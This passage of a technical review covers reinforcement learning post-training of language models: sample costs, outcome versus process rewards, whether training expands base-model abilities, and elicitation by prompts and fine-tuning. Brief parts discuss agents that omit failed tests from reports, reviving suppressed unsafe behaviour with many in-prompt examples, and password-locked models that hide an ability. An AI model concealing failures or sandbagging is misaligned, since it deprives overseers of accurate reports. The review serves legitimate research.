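up to logarithmic factors. The variant first tries a response from the current model. If it is wrong, the algorithm searches for the correct one by sampling from an equal mixture of the base model and uniformly random text, and trains on it. The margin limits the number of searches to about 1/γ², and each takes about 1/α draws. With γ = 0.1 and ε = 1%, the total is about 110,000 queries for α = 10^-3 and 100 million for α = 10^-6.

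Because p varies across prompts, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile Q(ε) so that p is at most Q(ε) on a share ε of prompts. If Q(5%) is 10^-4, the base model's chance of success is at most 10^-4 on 5% of prompts. A model with average error ε can fail on its worst prompts but has to learn the rest, so the search term becomes 1/Q(ε) instead of 1/α. They prove that in the worst case no algorithm using only the base model and outcome rewards can do substantially better.

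Searches can become much longer as the target error falls. For the imaginary benchmark with density 0.3 × p^(−0.7), Q(10%) is about 4.6 × 10^-4 and Q(1%) is about 2.2 × 10^-7, so lowering the target error from 10% to 1% makes each search about 2,200 times longer.

In the worst case, the quantile drops abruptly. With n labelled examples, pre-training can bring the average error down to about 1/(γ²n), but on the remaining prompts the model may do no better than random text. A random response of H tokens from a vocabulary of v is correct with probability v^(−H), which is about 10^-193 when v = 32 and H = 128. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that no pre-training algorithm can avoid this drop on every problem. Improving the average error with outcome rewards then takes resources that grow exponentially with response length.

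They also estimated the quantile for Qwen3-8B before and after its post-training, with 64 responses to each MATH-500 problem. Post-training raised the estimate over most of the range, but it was zero for both models on the hardest problems. Those zeros are weak evidence for an exponential barrier, because 64 failures are compatible with a p of up to 4.6%.

### Rewarding every step

Process rewards can prevent the number of samples needed from growing exponentially with response length. Suppose a checker shows after each token whether the response so far is correct. The algorithm can then redraw a wrong token without completing the response. If every correct token has probability at least q, a response of H tokens takes at most H/q token draws on average. With only an outcome reward, it may take an average of 1/q^H complete responses. In the earlier example of 50 choices with probability 0.8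 each, the average falls from about 70,000 complete responses to about 63 attempts at single choices.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove a matching result for training. They replace Q(ε) with a token-level likelihood quantile, which is based on the least probable token in each correct response. In the worst case, the search term then grows as H × v instead of v^H, where H is the response length in tokens and v is the vocabulary size. For 128 tokens and a vocabulary of 32, H × v is 4,096 and v^H is about 10^193.

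An experiment tested this on an artificial task of the same size, with prompts in 32 clusters. After pre-training, the correct responses for four clusters had probabilities below 10^-12. During 4,000 steps of training with outcome rewards, those probabilities stayed near zero and the overall error levelled off. With process rewards, the average probability of correct responses for the four clusters rose and the overall error kept falling.

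The waiting time alone explains why training on outcome rewards failed. Training drew about 500,000 responses for those four clusters, so the chance of finding a success was less than one in a million. The more informative result is that learning on the other clusters didn't help. The task's design makes this likely, because the clusters lie in nearly perpendicular directions and have little in common.

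Training with process rewards also requires step scores. One approach estimates the value of each prefix by sampling continuations from the model itself, then rewards each step by how much it changes that value. If no continuation succeeds, every estimate is zero and so is every step reward.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found this on a path-finding task. Each prompt described a graph with ten branches of length ten, and the model had to give the path from the centre to a named endpoint. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never succeeded, so step rewards estimated from its own continuations were always zero. When Prakash and Buvanesh estimated the step rewards with better models, which solved about 65% and 85% of these graphs, 50% to 60% of the rewards were non-zero. Training still failed, and the model often repeated characters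 or words until it reached its output limit. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the better models were too different from the model being trained.

### Where the assumptions may mislead

Both theories keep the network's features fixed, which may make the barrier seem harder to overcome than it is. Large networks can change their features during training, so learning on one prompt may raise p on others more than a last-layer model allows. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that fine-tuned networks behave roughly like linear ones, so the size of this effect is unclear. With fixed features, a margin and a convex loss, the last layer also can't get stuck in a poor solution. A large network has no such guarantee, so it may learn prompts with a moderate p more slowly than the theory predicts.

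Assuming a unique correct response makes good responses seem rarer than they are on most tasks, because p is the total probability of all acceptable wordings and solutions. It also assumes that the checker never accepts a wrong response. A real checker may accept some, and if these are more common than correct ones, training will mostly reinforce mistakes. The guarantee for process rewards likewise assumes that the checker never misjudges a partial response.

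The lower bounds are for worst-case problems, in which success on easy prompts need not help with hard ones. Real tasks often share vocabulary, facts and methods, so the exponential bounds may be far too pessimistic. But a first success takes 1/p samples on average, where p is the probability of a good response, as long as p stays the same. This holds for any network, whether or not it is linear or the problem has a unique answer.

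### Learning from easier prompts

Training on one prompt can change p on another, because the network uses the same parameters for both. For a small update, the change in ln p on a hard prompt is approximately the inner product of the update and the gradient of ln p on that prompt. p therefore rises on the hard prompt if the changes that help on easy prompts also help there. Small gains in the individual choices that make up a long response multiply. If a good response requires 50 choices, and training on other prompts raises the probability of each from 0.8 to 0.9, p rises about 360-fold, from 0.0014% to 0.5%, even if no sample on the hard prompt has succeeded.

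Prakash and Buvanesh solved their path-finding task this way. They mixed in an equal number of smaller graphs, with five branches of length five, and kept the same outcome reward and algorithm. The model learned to solve the larger graphs too. A model trained only on the smaller graphs reached about 65% on the larger ones.

Training on even easier graphs didn't help. With two branches of length five, the model learned to explore only two branches. With five branches of length two, it learned to look up the answer directly in the list of connections. A mixture of all four sizes worked, so developers may not need to know the right difficulty in advance.

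A curriculum, which orders tasks from easy to hard, can turn one long search into several short ones. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) gives conditions under which this exponentially reduces the number of samples needed. If C_∞ is a million and six stages each have a coefficient of 10, the stages need about 60 samples in total instead of a million, because their coefficients add instead of multiplying. *h1* (2025) proves a similar result for tasks of increasing length. In its simplified model, the curriculum reduces the number of samples needed from exponential to polynomial, as rewards for every step would.

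These savings require each stage to make success on the next one more likely. Qu and colleagues found that this doesn't always happen in mathematics. They trained on 256 hard problems together with 256 that the base model solved about 30% of the time. Compared with training on the hard problems alone, the model improved faster on them at first but levelled off at a lower success rate. They attribute this to ray interference, in which training keeps improving the model on prompts where it already earns rewards, at the expense of other prompts. The graphs differed only in size and could all be solved by the same search procedure, while a hard mathematics problem may need an idea that the easier ones don't.

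To train agents to report honestly on their work, developers can plant faults in test environments and reward agents for disclosing them. Whether this also raises p for faults that nobody planted depends on how similar the two situations are.

Qu and colleagues made more progress by adding the opening of a human-written solution to each hard problem. They chose the shortest opening from which the base model succeeded at least once, and trained on equal numbers of problems with and without it. This raised the share of hard problems solved within eight attempts by about 13% compared with training on the mixtures of easy and hard problems. The gain carried over to problems without the opening, apparently because the model often revisited the supplied steps and learned to reach similar points by itself. When they told the model not to restate those steps, it solved more problems with the opening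 but fewer without it.

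## Whether reinforcement learning reaches beyond the base model

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the model produces, so a trained model might solve only the problems that its base model already solved occasionally. Some researchers argue that training merely sharpens the model, making correct responses it could already produce more probable. Others argue that training can enable the model to solve problems that the base model fails to solve no matter how many attempts it gets.

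The usual test compares pass@k before and after training. If training only sharpens the base model's distribution, the trained model should lead at small k and the base model should catch up as k grows. If training expands the model's reach, the trained model should stay ahead at large k.

### Base models that catch up

Much of the later work responds to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). In mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other developers had trained with rewards for correct final answers. They varied the number of responses per problem, k, up to 128 or 1,024 depending on the benchmark. The trained models led at k = 1 on all six benchmarks, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative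 science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming and in mathematics problems that include images.

The base models also solved nearly every problem that the trained models solved. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model didn't and missed four that the base model solved.

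Lucky guesses don't seem to explain much of this. For each model, Yue and colleagues read the correct responses to the 25 school mathematics problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. The base model gave valid reasoning at least once on 24 of its problems, and the trained model did so on 23 of its own.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH and tested it during training. The table shows results on 821 held-out Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500.

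| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The first 150 steps more than doubled pass@1 and hardly changed pass@256. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 on Omni-MATH by about 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. Three of the other algorithms tested finished 0.1 to 0.6 points above the base model at k = 256. In this experiment, the loss in pass@256 came mostly from continuing to train after the large gains in pass@1 had ended.

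One possible reason the base model leads at large k is that training reduces diversity. Training makes a model's token choices less random, so its responses to a prompt resemble each other more and extra samples add less. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature, which controls how random the choices are, until its choices were as random as the base model's. This improved pass@k slightly, but the base model stayed ahead at large k. Sampling 32 responses per prompt during training instead of 8 also helped a little.

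They go further and conclude that the trained model's lines of reasoning already exist in the base model's output. Their evidence is perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token. On two AIME problems, the base model gave the trained model's responses low perplexity, similar to that of its own more typical responses. But an average over tokens can hide a rare step. In a response of 1,000 tokens, a single token with probability one in a million raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%, although it makes the response a million times rarer.

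Distillation had a different effect. A model trained on responses from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its base model at every k tested. Because the responses came from DeepSeek-R1, the base model didn't have to generate them itself.

### Questions gained and questions lost

Average scores can hide the fact that a trained model solves some new questions but no longer solves others. Wu and colleagues therefore counted the questions that both the base model and the trained model solved at least once, those that only the trained model solved (support expansion), and those that only the base model solved (support shrinkage). Each row below compares a trained model with its base model on mathematics, science, programming, factual questions and logic puzzles, using 1,024 to 16,384 draws per question.

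| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

People who believe that reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve most often cite ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). Its developers train for much longer than usual on a broad mix of tasks. A penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy, which they periodically replace with a newer one. They reported that the method lets a model solve more puzzles of the kinds where the base model does poorly. Four of them also co-wrote the study by Wu and colleagues, which supports that report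 for some tasks. On three kinds of puzzle, including colouring graphs with 20 nodes, ProRL stayed ahead of the base model up to the largest number of draws.

On other tasks, ProRL's lead over the base model disappeared or reversed with more attempts. On another graph-colouring task, ProRL raised the success rate of a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every question within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL's success rate was 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts it was 30%, compared with 40% for the base model.

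Losses outnumber gains in every row, but the base models also solved far more questions than they failed. The starting model for ProRL version 2 solved 2,563 questions and failed 841. After training, the model lost 6.8% of the solved questions and gained 5.7% of the failed ones. On mathematics alone, it lost 4.4% and gained 6.6%. The model therefore lost and gained questions at similar rates.

Chance inflates the counts of both gained and lost questions. If a question has a 10^-4 probability of success per draw under both models, 8,192 draws include a success 56% of the time. The question then has a 25% chance of counting as gained and a 25% chance of counting as lost, even though its probability of success hasn't changed. The difference between the two counts is therefore more trustworthy than either count alone.

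When a test has few problems, chance alone can explain a drop in pass@k. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) compares Qwen3-14B before and after 200 training steps. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The test had 30 problems, so the trained model solved 19 instead of 20. A problem that a model solves on 2% of draws has a 27% chance of going unsolved in 64 draws, so a second set of draws from the same model could easily differ by one problem. The trained model's failure to solve any of the ten problems the base model missed is more telling. Verma cancelled a longer training run because of this result, but calls it decisive only for that setup and notes that it doesn't test ProRL's recipe.

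### A puzzle the base model never solved

A base model trained on a great deal of mathematics can already solve most problems in a familiar mathematics benchmark if given enough attempts, which leaves little room for reinforcement learning to expand what it can solve. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built a task that no model had seen. They took Manufactoria, an old computer game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a small programming language for its solutions. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept exactly those tapes that contain a given sequence of colours. A program counts as correct only if it handles every test tape properly.

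Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Given these 12,800 failures, its average p on the puzzles was probably below 0.023%. Ordinary training with an all-or-nothing reward made no progress, as expected when whole groups of responses fail.

Sun and colleagues then began with partial credit, rewarding the share of test tapes that a program handled correctly. This reward levelled off after about 100 steps, with the rate of complete solutions still below 1%. At that point they switched to the all-or-nothing reward. The rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then suddenly climbed to nearly 100%. The trained model solved all the test puzzles, none of which it had trained on.

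The long plateau makes sense given the number of draws. Each step sampled 16 responses to each of 48 puzzles, or 768 in all. If partial credit had raised the average p to only one in 10,000, the 450 steps would have produced about 35 complete solutions. Partial credit only had to make complete solutions common enough for the all-or-nothing reward to reinforce them, rather than teach the whole solution itself.

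The recipe failed on a harder family of puzzles, where partial credit rose a little and levelled off, and the model never produced a complete solution. Sun and colleagues also tried replacing partial credit with practice on related puzzles. Practice on matching patterns of colours led to success, but practice on puzzles of about the same difficulty that treat the colours as binary numbers didn't.

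They used a second task, writing programs that simulate bouncing balls, to test how far such learning carries over. The base model sometimes solved the simplest versions, so an all-or-nothing reward was enough from the start. After training, the model solved 70% to 85% of the simplest versions but under 10% of the hardest. It also solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two skills it had practised separately, up from almost none. On problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as recognising a perfectly repeating path, its success rate stayed near zero.

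### A search agent that pulls ahead

An agent with tools can get new information during an attempt, which might let training achieve more. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of tool use. T matters for questions such as the nationality of a film's director, because the agent must find the director's name before it can search for the nationality, and repeating the first search doesn't help.

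One study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions with a simple search tool, then drew 64 attempts at each of 300 test questions. The hardest of the three categories had 100 questions that required two dependent searches. On these, with up to five rounds of search, the base model scored 0.363 on a single attempt and the trained model scored 0.335. The trained model overtook the base model near k = 4 attempts and led by 0.81 to 0.77 at k = 64. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern.

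The trained model gained five questions and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split at least this unevenly 22% of the time. The split was also five to one on questions with two independent searches. Pooling the two categories lowers this probability to about 4%, but that choice is made after seeing the results. On mathematics without tools, which wasn't part of the training, the model gained three problems and lost three.

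Zhai and colleagues describe the gained questions as ones the base model couldn't solve at any sampling budget, but they drew only 64 attempts, too few to rule out a p of a few percent. They also conclude that training shifted probability among strategies the base model already used, towards those that more often led to a correct answer. Training didn't teach the agent to search for longer, since both models stopped improving after two rounds.

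Diversity may explain part of the lead at large k. In 64 attempts at a question, the trained model produced 45.5 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40.1 for the base model. A third model, which had imitated expert solutions to the same 200 training questions, produced only 14.7. It gained three of the hardest questions and lost seven, so imitating expert solutions doesn't always help a model solve more questions.

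### Facts in the tail

Reinforcement learning can be very useful even when it only shifts probability among responses the base model could already give. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions without writing out any reasoning. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They removed test questions about facts that also appeared in the training set, so the models couldn't pass by memorising the training answers. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, accuracy rose from 30% to 46% for Llama, from 23% to 37% for OLMo and from 21% to 34% for Qwen.

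The trained model did as well with one or two samples as the base model did with 16 or 32. With 256 samples each, the gap between them had narrowed substantially. Most of the facts that the model began to give after training had already appeared in the base model's output, but too rarely to show up in a single answer.

The researchers also checked which wrong answers training corrected. They drew 128 answers to each test question from the base model and counted the correct ones. The trained model's most likely answer was right about 52% of the time when 9 to 16 of the base model's answers were correct, and 6% to 13% of the time when none were. Training had never rewarded these facts, so the models must have become better at recalling facts in general.

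The model learned most from questions it had rarely answered correctly before training. Questions with no correct answer in 128 draws made up about 18% of the training data, yet training on them alone produced 83% of the full gain. Training on an equally large set of questions that the base model usually answered correctly produced 31%. Correct answers to the harder questions still appeared during training, which draws repeatedly, and the reward then made them more common. Some of these answers may have had a p of 1% or more, which 128 draws can miss.

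The gains shrank or disappeared when rewards became too rare. On SimpleQA, where the base models were right only about 4% to 5% of the time, training made no consistent difference. On Natural Questions, Llama's score reached 32% instead of 46% when the checker required the exact wording of the reference answer. The model's knowledge was the same, but fewer of its correct answers earned a reward.

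These gains on the first draw are what matter for behaviour that nobody can check at the time of use, such as honest reporting. Losses at large k matter when someone plans to draw many responses from the trained model and can pick out a good one.

### Changing the starting probability

All these studies used the base model's existing probabilities, so easy and hard tasks differed in other ways too. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* describes a more direct experiment. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned copies of each model to make a single target, a line from a film, either more or less probable. The reward was all-or-nothing. The table gives the probability of producing the line before and after reinforcement learning, measured with 10,000 samples.

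| Model | Unmodified: before → after | Raised first: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 42.8% → 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.8% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.0% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 8.0% → 92.5% |

In the suppressed copies, the probability of a good response was 0% both before and after training. The starting probability mattered more than model size, as the largest model failed without help and the smallest succeeded once its probability had been raised. Starting probabilities just under 0.5% led to slow progress, which is consistent with the policy gradient being proportional to the probability of a good response. A longer run might have been enough in those cases.

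A second experiment used one AIME problem, which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 3.9% of the time. Training with all-or-nothing rewards raised this to 10.2%. The researchers then had another model award partial credit for reaching any of five steps in a known solution, and the success rate rose to 92.2%. The suppressed copy learned to earn substantial partial credit but still never gave the right answer.

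These experiments used only one quotation and one mathematics problem, so they show the effect clearly but don't measure how large it is in general. Suppression may also damage a model in ways that natural rarity doesn't. The success with partial credit required someone to know the solution in order to reward its steps, so it didn't come from the model's own exploration alone.

Worked solutions can supply similar information before reinforcement learning starts. In *CoScale-RL*, Chen, Gao and Wu (2026) fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter model on an average of about six solutions per problem, then applied reinforcement learning, drawing more responses for the difficult problems. Accuracy on held-out problems from the same source rose from 2.6% to 14.2%. Fine-tuning on one solution each for a larger set of problems, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, reached 5.6%. These figures are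 for single attempts, so they don't show whether the model could also solve more problems at large k.

### How both sides can be right

Much of the disagreement comes from assuming that a model can't solve a problem because it didn't solve it in k draws. Suppose training changes p from 0.3 to 0.9 on problem A and from 0.01 to 0.001 on problem B.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 | pass@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
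| Base model | 15.5% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| Trained model | 45% | 61% | over 99.9% |

The trained model is far better with one draw, far worse with 256, and equally good with 10,000. Training made correct answers to problem B ten times rarer, but a study that stopped at k = 256 might report that the model could no longer solve it. If the two values of p for B were reversed, the same study would report a new ability.

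Losses like the one on B are side effects of training. With an exact checker, the target policy under a KL penalty raises the probability of every good response by the same factor relative to the bad ones, so it never makes a prompt harder. Real training can make a prompt harder because it samples only a finite number of responses and uses the same parameters for every prompt. A change that helps on A can make B's solution less likely, and nothing corrects this if B's solution stops appearing in the samples.

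Longer training can help or hurt. Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 300 steps. On one set of olympiad problems, its pass@256 fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, it rose from 70% to 73% and then ended at 67%, which is one problem above and one problem below where it started. In the Manufactoria experiment, by contrast, training would have looked like a failure if it had stopped 400 steps after the switch to all-or-nothing rewards. More steps help if the model is still producing rare successes, but can do harm if they only make it more likely to repeat what it already does.

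The tasks also differ. The clearest evidence of sharpening comes from mathematics, where the base models already solved most problems within a few hundred draws. The largest expansion came on an invented puzzle that the base model had not practiced, though it had most of the component skills. Partial credit on that puzzle provided information that a final pass or fail doesn't contain, and search results similarly gave the agent additional information.

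### Telling moved probability from added ability

The base model gives every permitted response some probability, so deciding whether reinforcement learning reaches beyond it depends on why success was rare. Success may have been rare because many fairly likely choices all had to go right. In the earlier example of 50 choices with probability 0.8 each, 128 draws solve the problem about 0.2% of the time. If training raises the probability per choice to 0.99, a single draw solves it about 60% of the time. On a pass@128 test, this would look like a new ability, even though the base model already made each choice correctly 80% of the time.

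Alternatively, a single step may have been almost impossible for the base model, for instance because it needs an idea the model hardly ever produces. If training makes such a step common, there is a stronger case that it added something.

Verma took 2,048 tokens of mathematical text written by Qwen3-14B and measured how much reinforcement learning changed the probability of each. The half of the tokens where the base model was most uncertain accounted for 99.8% of the total change, and the most uncertain 5% for about half. This is consistent with training mostly shifting probability among tokens to which the base model already gave substantial probability. But the base model wrote the text, so the measurement couldn't detect steps that only the trained model takes.

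A better test would start with correct solutions that the trained model finds and the base model misses. Researchers could estimate the base model's prefix value at many points along each solution, as Bachmann and colleagues did to detect lucky guesses. If the prefix value rises gradually, the base model could take each step but failed to complete the whole sequence. If it stays near zero and then jumps after one particular step, the base model lacked that step. To support that conclusion, the jump would have to recur across different solutions to the same problem, since the base model might have another way to reach the answer.

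The same solutions could also help to estimate p. Researchers can compute both models' probabilities for any response, so they can weight each correct response from the trained model by the base model's probability divided by the trained model's. The average weight over all the trained model's draws, with failures counted as zero, estimates the base model's chance of succeeding with the approaches the trained model uses. This can work even if the base model has never succeeded in any sample, although for long responses the ratios may vary so much that the estimate is very noisy.

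The comparison with plain sampling would also be fairer if the base model had as many attempts as training used. Sun and colleagues gave the base model 12,800 attempts across their test puzzles, while the successful training run drew roughly 420,000 responses to similar puzzles. If the base model still found no correct solution in 420,000 attempts, its average p on the puzzles would very likely be below one in 100,000, and selection among its own complete solutions could hardly explain training's success.

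## Elicitation: making a rare behaviour common by changing the context or weights

A model that fails hundreds of thousands of times on one prompt may still succeed on another. The base probability p depends on both the model and the prompt, and a small change in the prompt can shift it by orders of magnitude. For example, a coding agent that almost never admits a failed test in its ordinary report may admit it readily when the developer asks for a confession. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, by changing the prompt, supplying the start of the response, or training it briefly on examples.

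*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting an ability from possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it responds well across typical inputs for the task. It possesses the ability if it would do so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt for translating French words could tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. By this definition, a tiny p under one prompt can't show that an ability is missing, because another reasonable prompt might bring it out.

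### Demonstrations as evidence

A simple model explains how prompts can have such large effects. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) treats a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one, which might reflect different sources of training text. If the well-behaved component has weight w, the probability of a response is

P(y | x) = w × P_good(y | x) + (1 − w) × P_bad(y | x)

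The prompt changes w. A demonstration, which is a worked example of the desired behaviour placed in the prompt, does so by Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × P_good(demonstration) / P_bad(demonstration)

The odds are w/(1 − w), and the fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. The table starts from w = 10^-6 and assumes a likelihood ratio of 10 for each demonstration.

| Demonstrations | Weight of the well-behaved component | Expected draws until it produces a response |
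|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1 million |
| 2 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 4 | 1% | about 100 |
| 6 | 50% | 2 |
| 8 | 99% | about 1 |

If the well-behaved component of a base model has weight w, plain sampling takes 1/w draws on average to get a response from it. Putting demonstrations of good behaviour in the prompt raises that weight, and it takes about ln(1/w)/ln(r) of them to reach even odds, where r is how many times more likely each demonstration is under the well-behaved component than under the other one. With r = 10, making w a thousand times smaller adds only three demonstrations. With r = 2 and w at one in a million, about 20 demonstrations are enough. If the demonstrations come from the well-behaved component, the average of ln(r) is the KL divergence between the two components, so fewer demonstrations are needed when the components would write very different things.

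Selecting the best of N draws can raise a response's probability at most N-fold. Demonstrations aren't bound by this limit because they change the distribution being sampled. But they can't raise p, the probability of a good response, above the success rate of the model's well-behaved component. If that component solves a hard problem once in a thousand tries, p is at most one in a thousand even when the component's weight, w, reaches 1.

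Demonstrations also fail to separate components that predict them equally well. Suppose an honest component has weight 10^-6, and another, which reports a failed test whether or not one failed, has weight 10^-5. If every demonstration discloses a real failure, both weights grow by the same factor, and the second component stays ten times as probable as the first. Suppose we then add two demonstrations in which the tests passed and the report mentions no failure. If each is ten times as likely under the honest component as under the other, the honest component becomes ten times as probable as the other.

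### How well the mixture picture fits

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the model infers a hidden concept that the examples share. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this idea into a formula for the probability of the next example after n examples:

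P(next) = [w × g^(Kn+1) + (1 − w) × b^(Kn+1)] / [w × g^(Kn) + (1 − w) × b^(Kn)]

Here g and b are the probabilities that the two components give each example, and K measures how much the model learns from an example. Each example multiplies the odds by (g/b)^K. This is the mixture calculation, except that K adjusts how strongly each example counts as evidence.

Arora and colleagues trained small models on artificial text from five random processes. They fitted several formulas to the first 5% of each learning curve and used them to predict the rest. The Bayesian formula had the smallest average error, 4.9%, compared with 6.2% for a power law. Most differences between the formulas were not statistically significant on seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Arora and colleagues therefore don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

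They also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and decline harmful ones. Tuning lowered the fitted starting weight of unsafe behaviours, but their weight still approached its maximum when the prompt contained enough unsafe examples. By the same calculation, prompting can therefore easily elicit good behaviour or bring back suppressed bad behaviour.

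The mixture picture fails in several ways. Xie and colleagues found that the order of the examples matters, whereas multiplying likelihood ratios gives the same answer in any order. They also found that a model sometimes does better with no examples than with a few. The calculation also treats examples as independent, so it overcounts near-copies. After the first of six near-copies of one report, either component could predict the others by repetition, so the six provide less evidence than six independent reports would. And if no component produces the behaviour, the prompt can't elicit it by raising a component's weight.

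### Opening words

The model also conditions on the first words of a response, so a developer who controls the sampling program can write them and let the model continue. Suppose the base model starts with a certain opening with probability q, and the opening has prefix value v, the chance that the finished response is good. The opening then contributes q × v to p. If the developer supplies the opening, the chance of a good response becomes v. With q = 10^-5 and v = 0.9, the opening contributes only about one in 110,000 to p, but supplying it raises the chance of a good response to 90%.

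The opening must not prejudge the facts. "One test still fails" commits an agent to a claim that may be false, but after "Problems I could not fix:" it can still write "none".

In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) studied how early words narrow what follows. They measured a branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. In the models they studied, alignment tuning, which includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, typically reduced this factor two- to fivefold. At the start of a response, it could fall from 12 to 1.2. Over five tokens, that is a fall from about 250,000 plausible openings to two or three. If a good response needs an opening that tuning has made rare, drawing more samples is a poor way to get it.

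The branching factor usually falls as a response gets longer. When the researchers replaced the start of a response with random tokens, the factor jumped and then fell again as the model continued. This happened in both tuned and untuned models, so the fall comes partly from the model conditioning on its own text.

Another experiment tested whether a few words could have the same effect as tuning. The base model Llama-3-70B wrote most of each response. Whenever its most likely next token had low probability, the smaller but tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word. Most of these words came early, and the branching factor fell towards the range of tuned models. Yang and colleagues take this as support for the hypothesis that tuning steers a model into narrow continuations it could already produce. However, a low branching factor only means that the continuations are predictable, and predictable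 continuations can still be bad.

They also cut a reasoning model's responses at the 25th or 200th token and had it write a new ending. Accuracy fell, and they recommend branching early. Early branching gives more varied samples, but that doesn't explain why accuracy fell. A new ending sampled with the same settings has the same distribution as the old one, so average accuracy shouldn't change unless the original responses were a selected group or the procedure differed in some other way.

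### Partial solutions

A partial solution works like a long opening. Qu and colleagues added the openings of human-written solutions to hard training problems, and the gain from training carried over to problems without them. Suppose that a model working without the opening has a 1% chance of reaching a point similar to where the opening ends. If training raises its success rate from that point from 1% to 50%, its overall probability of success, p, rises from 0.01% to 0.5%. The chance that a group of eight responses contains a success then rises from 0.08% to about 4%.

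The table gives their results on the 256 hard training problems, tested without openings.

| Training | Success on one attempt | Success within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on the problems alone | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with and without openings | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Imitation of complete human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of openings followed by the model's own successful endings | 5.1% | 24.5% |

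The untrained model had failed 128 times on each of these problems when the researchers selected them, yet it solved some on retesting. Ordinary reinforcement learning also achieved most of the gain in single-attempt success. The openings mattered far more when training included 1,000 easier problems, where single-attempt success on the hard problems was 14.0% with openings and 2.2% without. The model had also learned more than the answers to its training problems, since in the same comparison its success within 16 attempts on a separate mathematics competition, the 2025 HMMT, was 70% with openings and 60% without.

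Training the model to imitate complete solutions worked much worse than reinforcement learning, even though those solutions included the openings. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between human-written solutions and the model's own way of reasoning. Learning to reproduce unfamiliar text disrupted reasoning that had worked, whereas a model given only an opening could write the rest in its own style.

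### Models trained to hide an ability

Fine-tuning on demonstrations changes the weights, so the behaviour no longer depends on a special prompt. It can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning by raising p, as in the film-line experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. But when fine-tuning fails on an ordinary model, nobody knows whether the method was too weak or the model lacked the ability.

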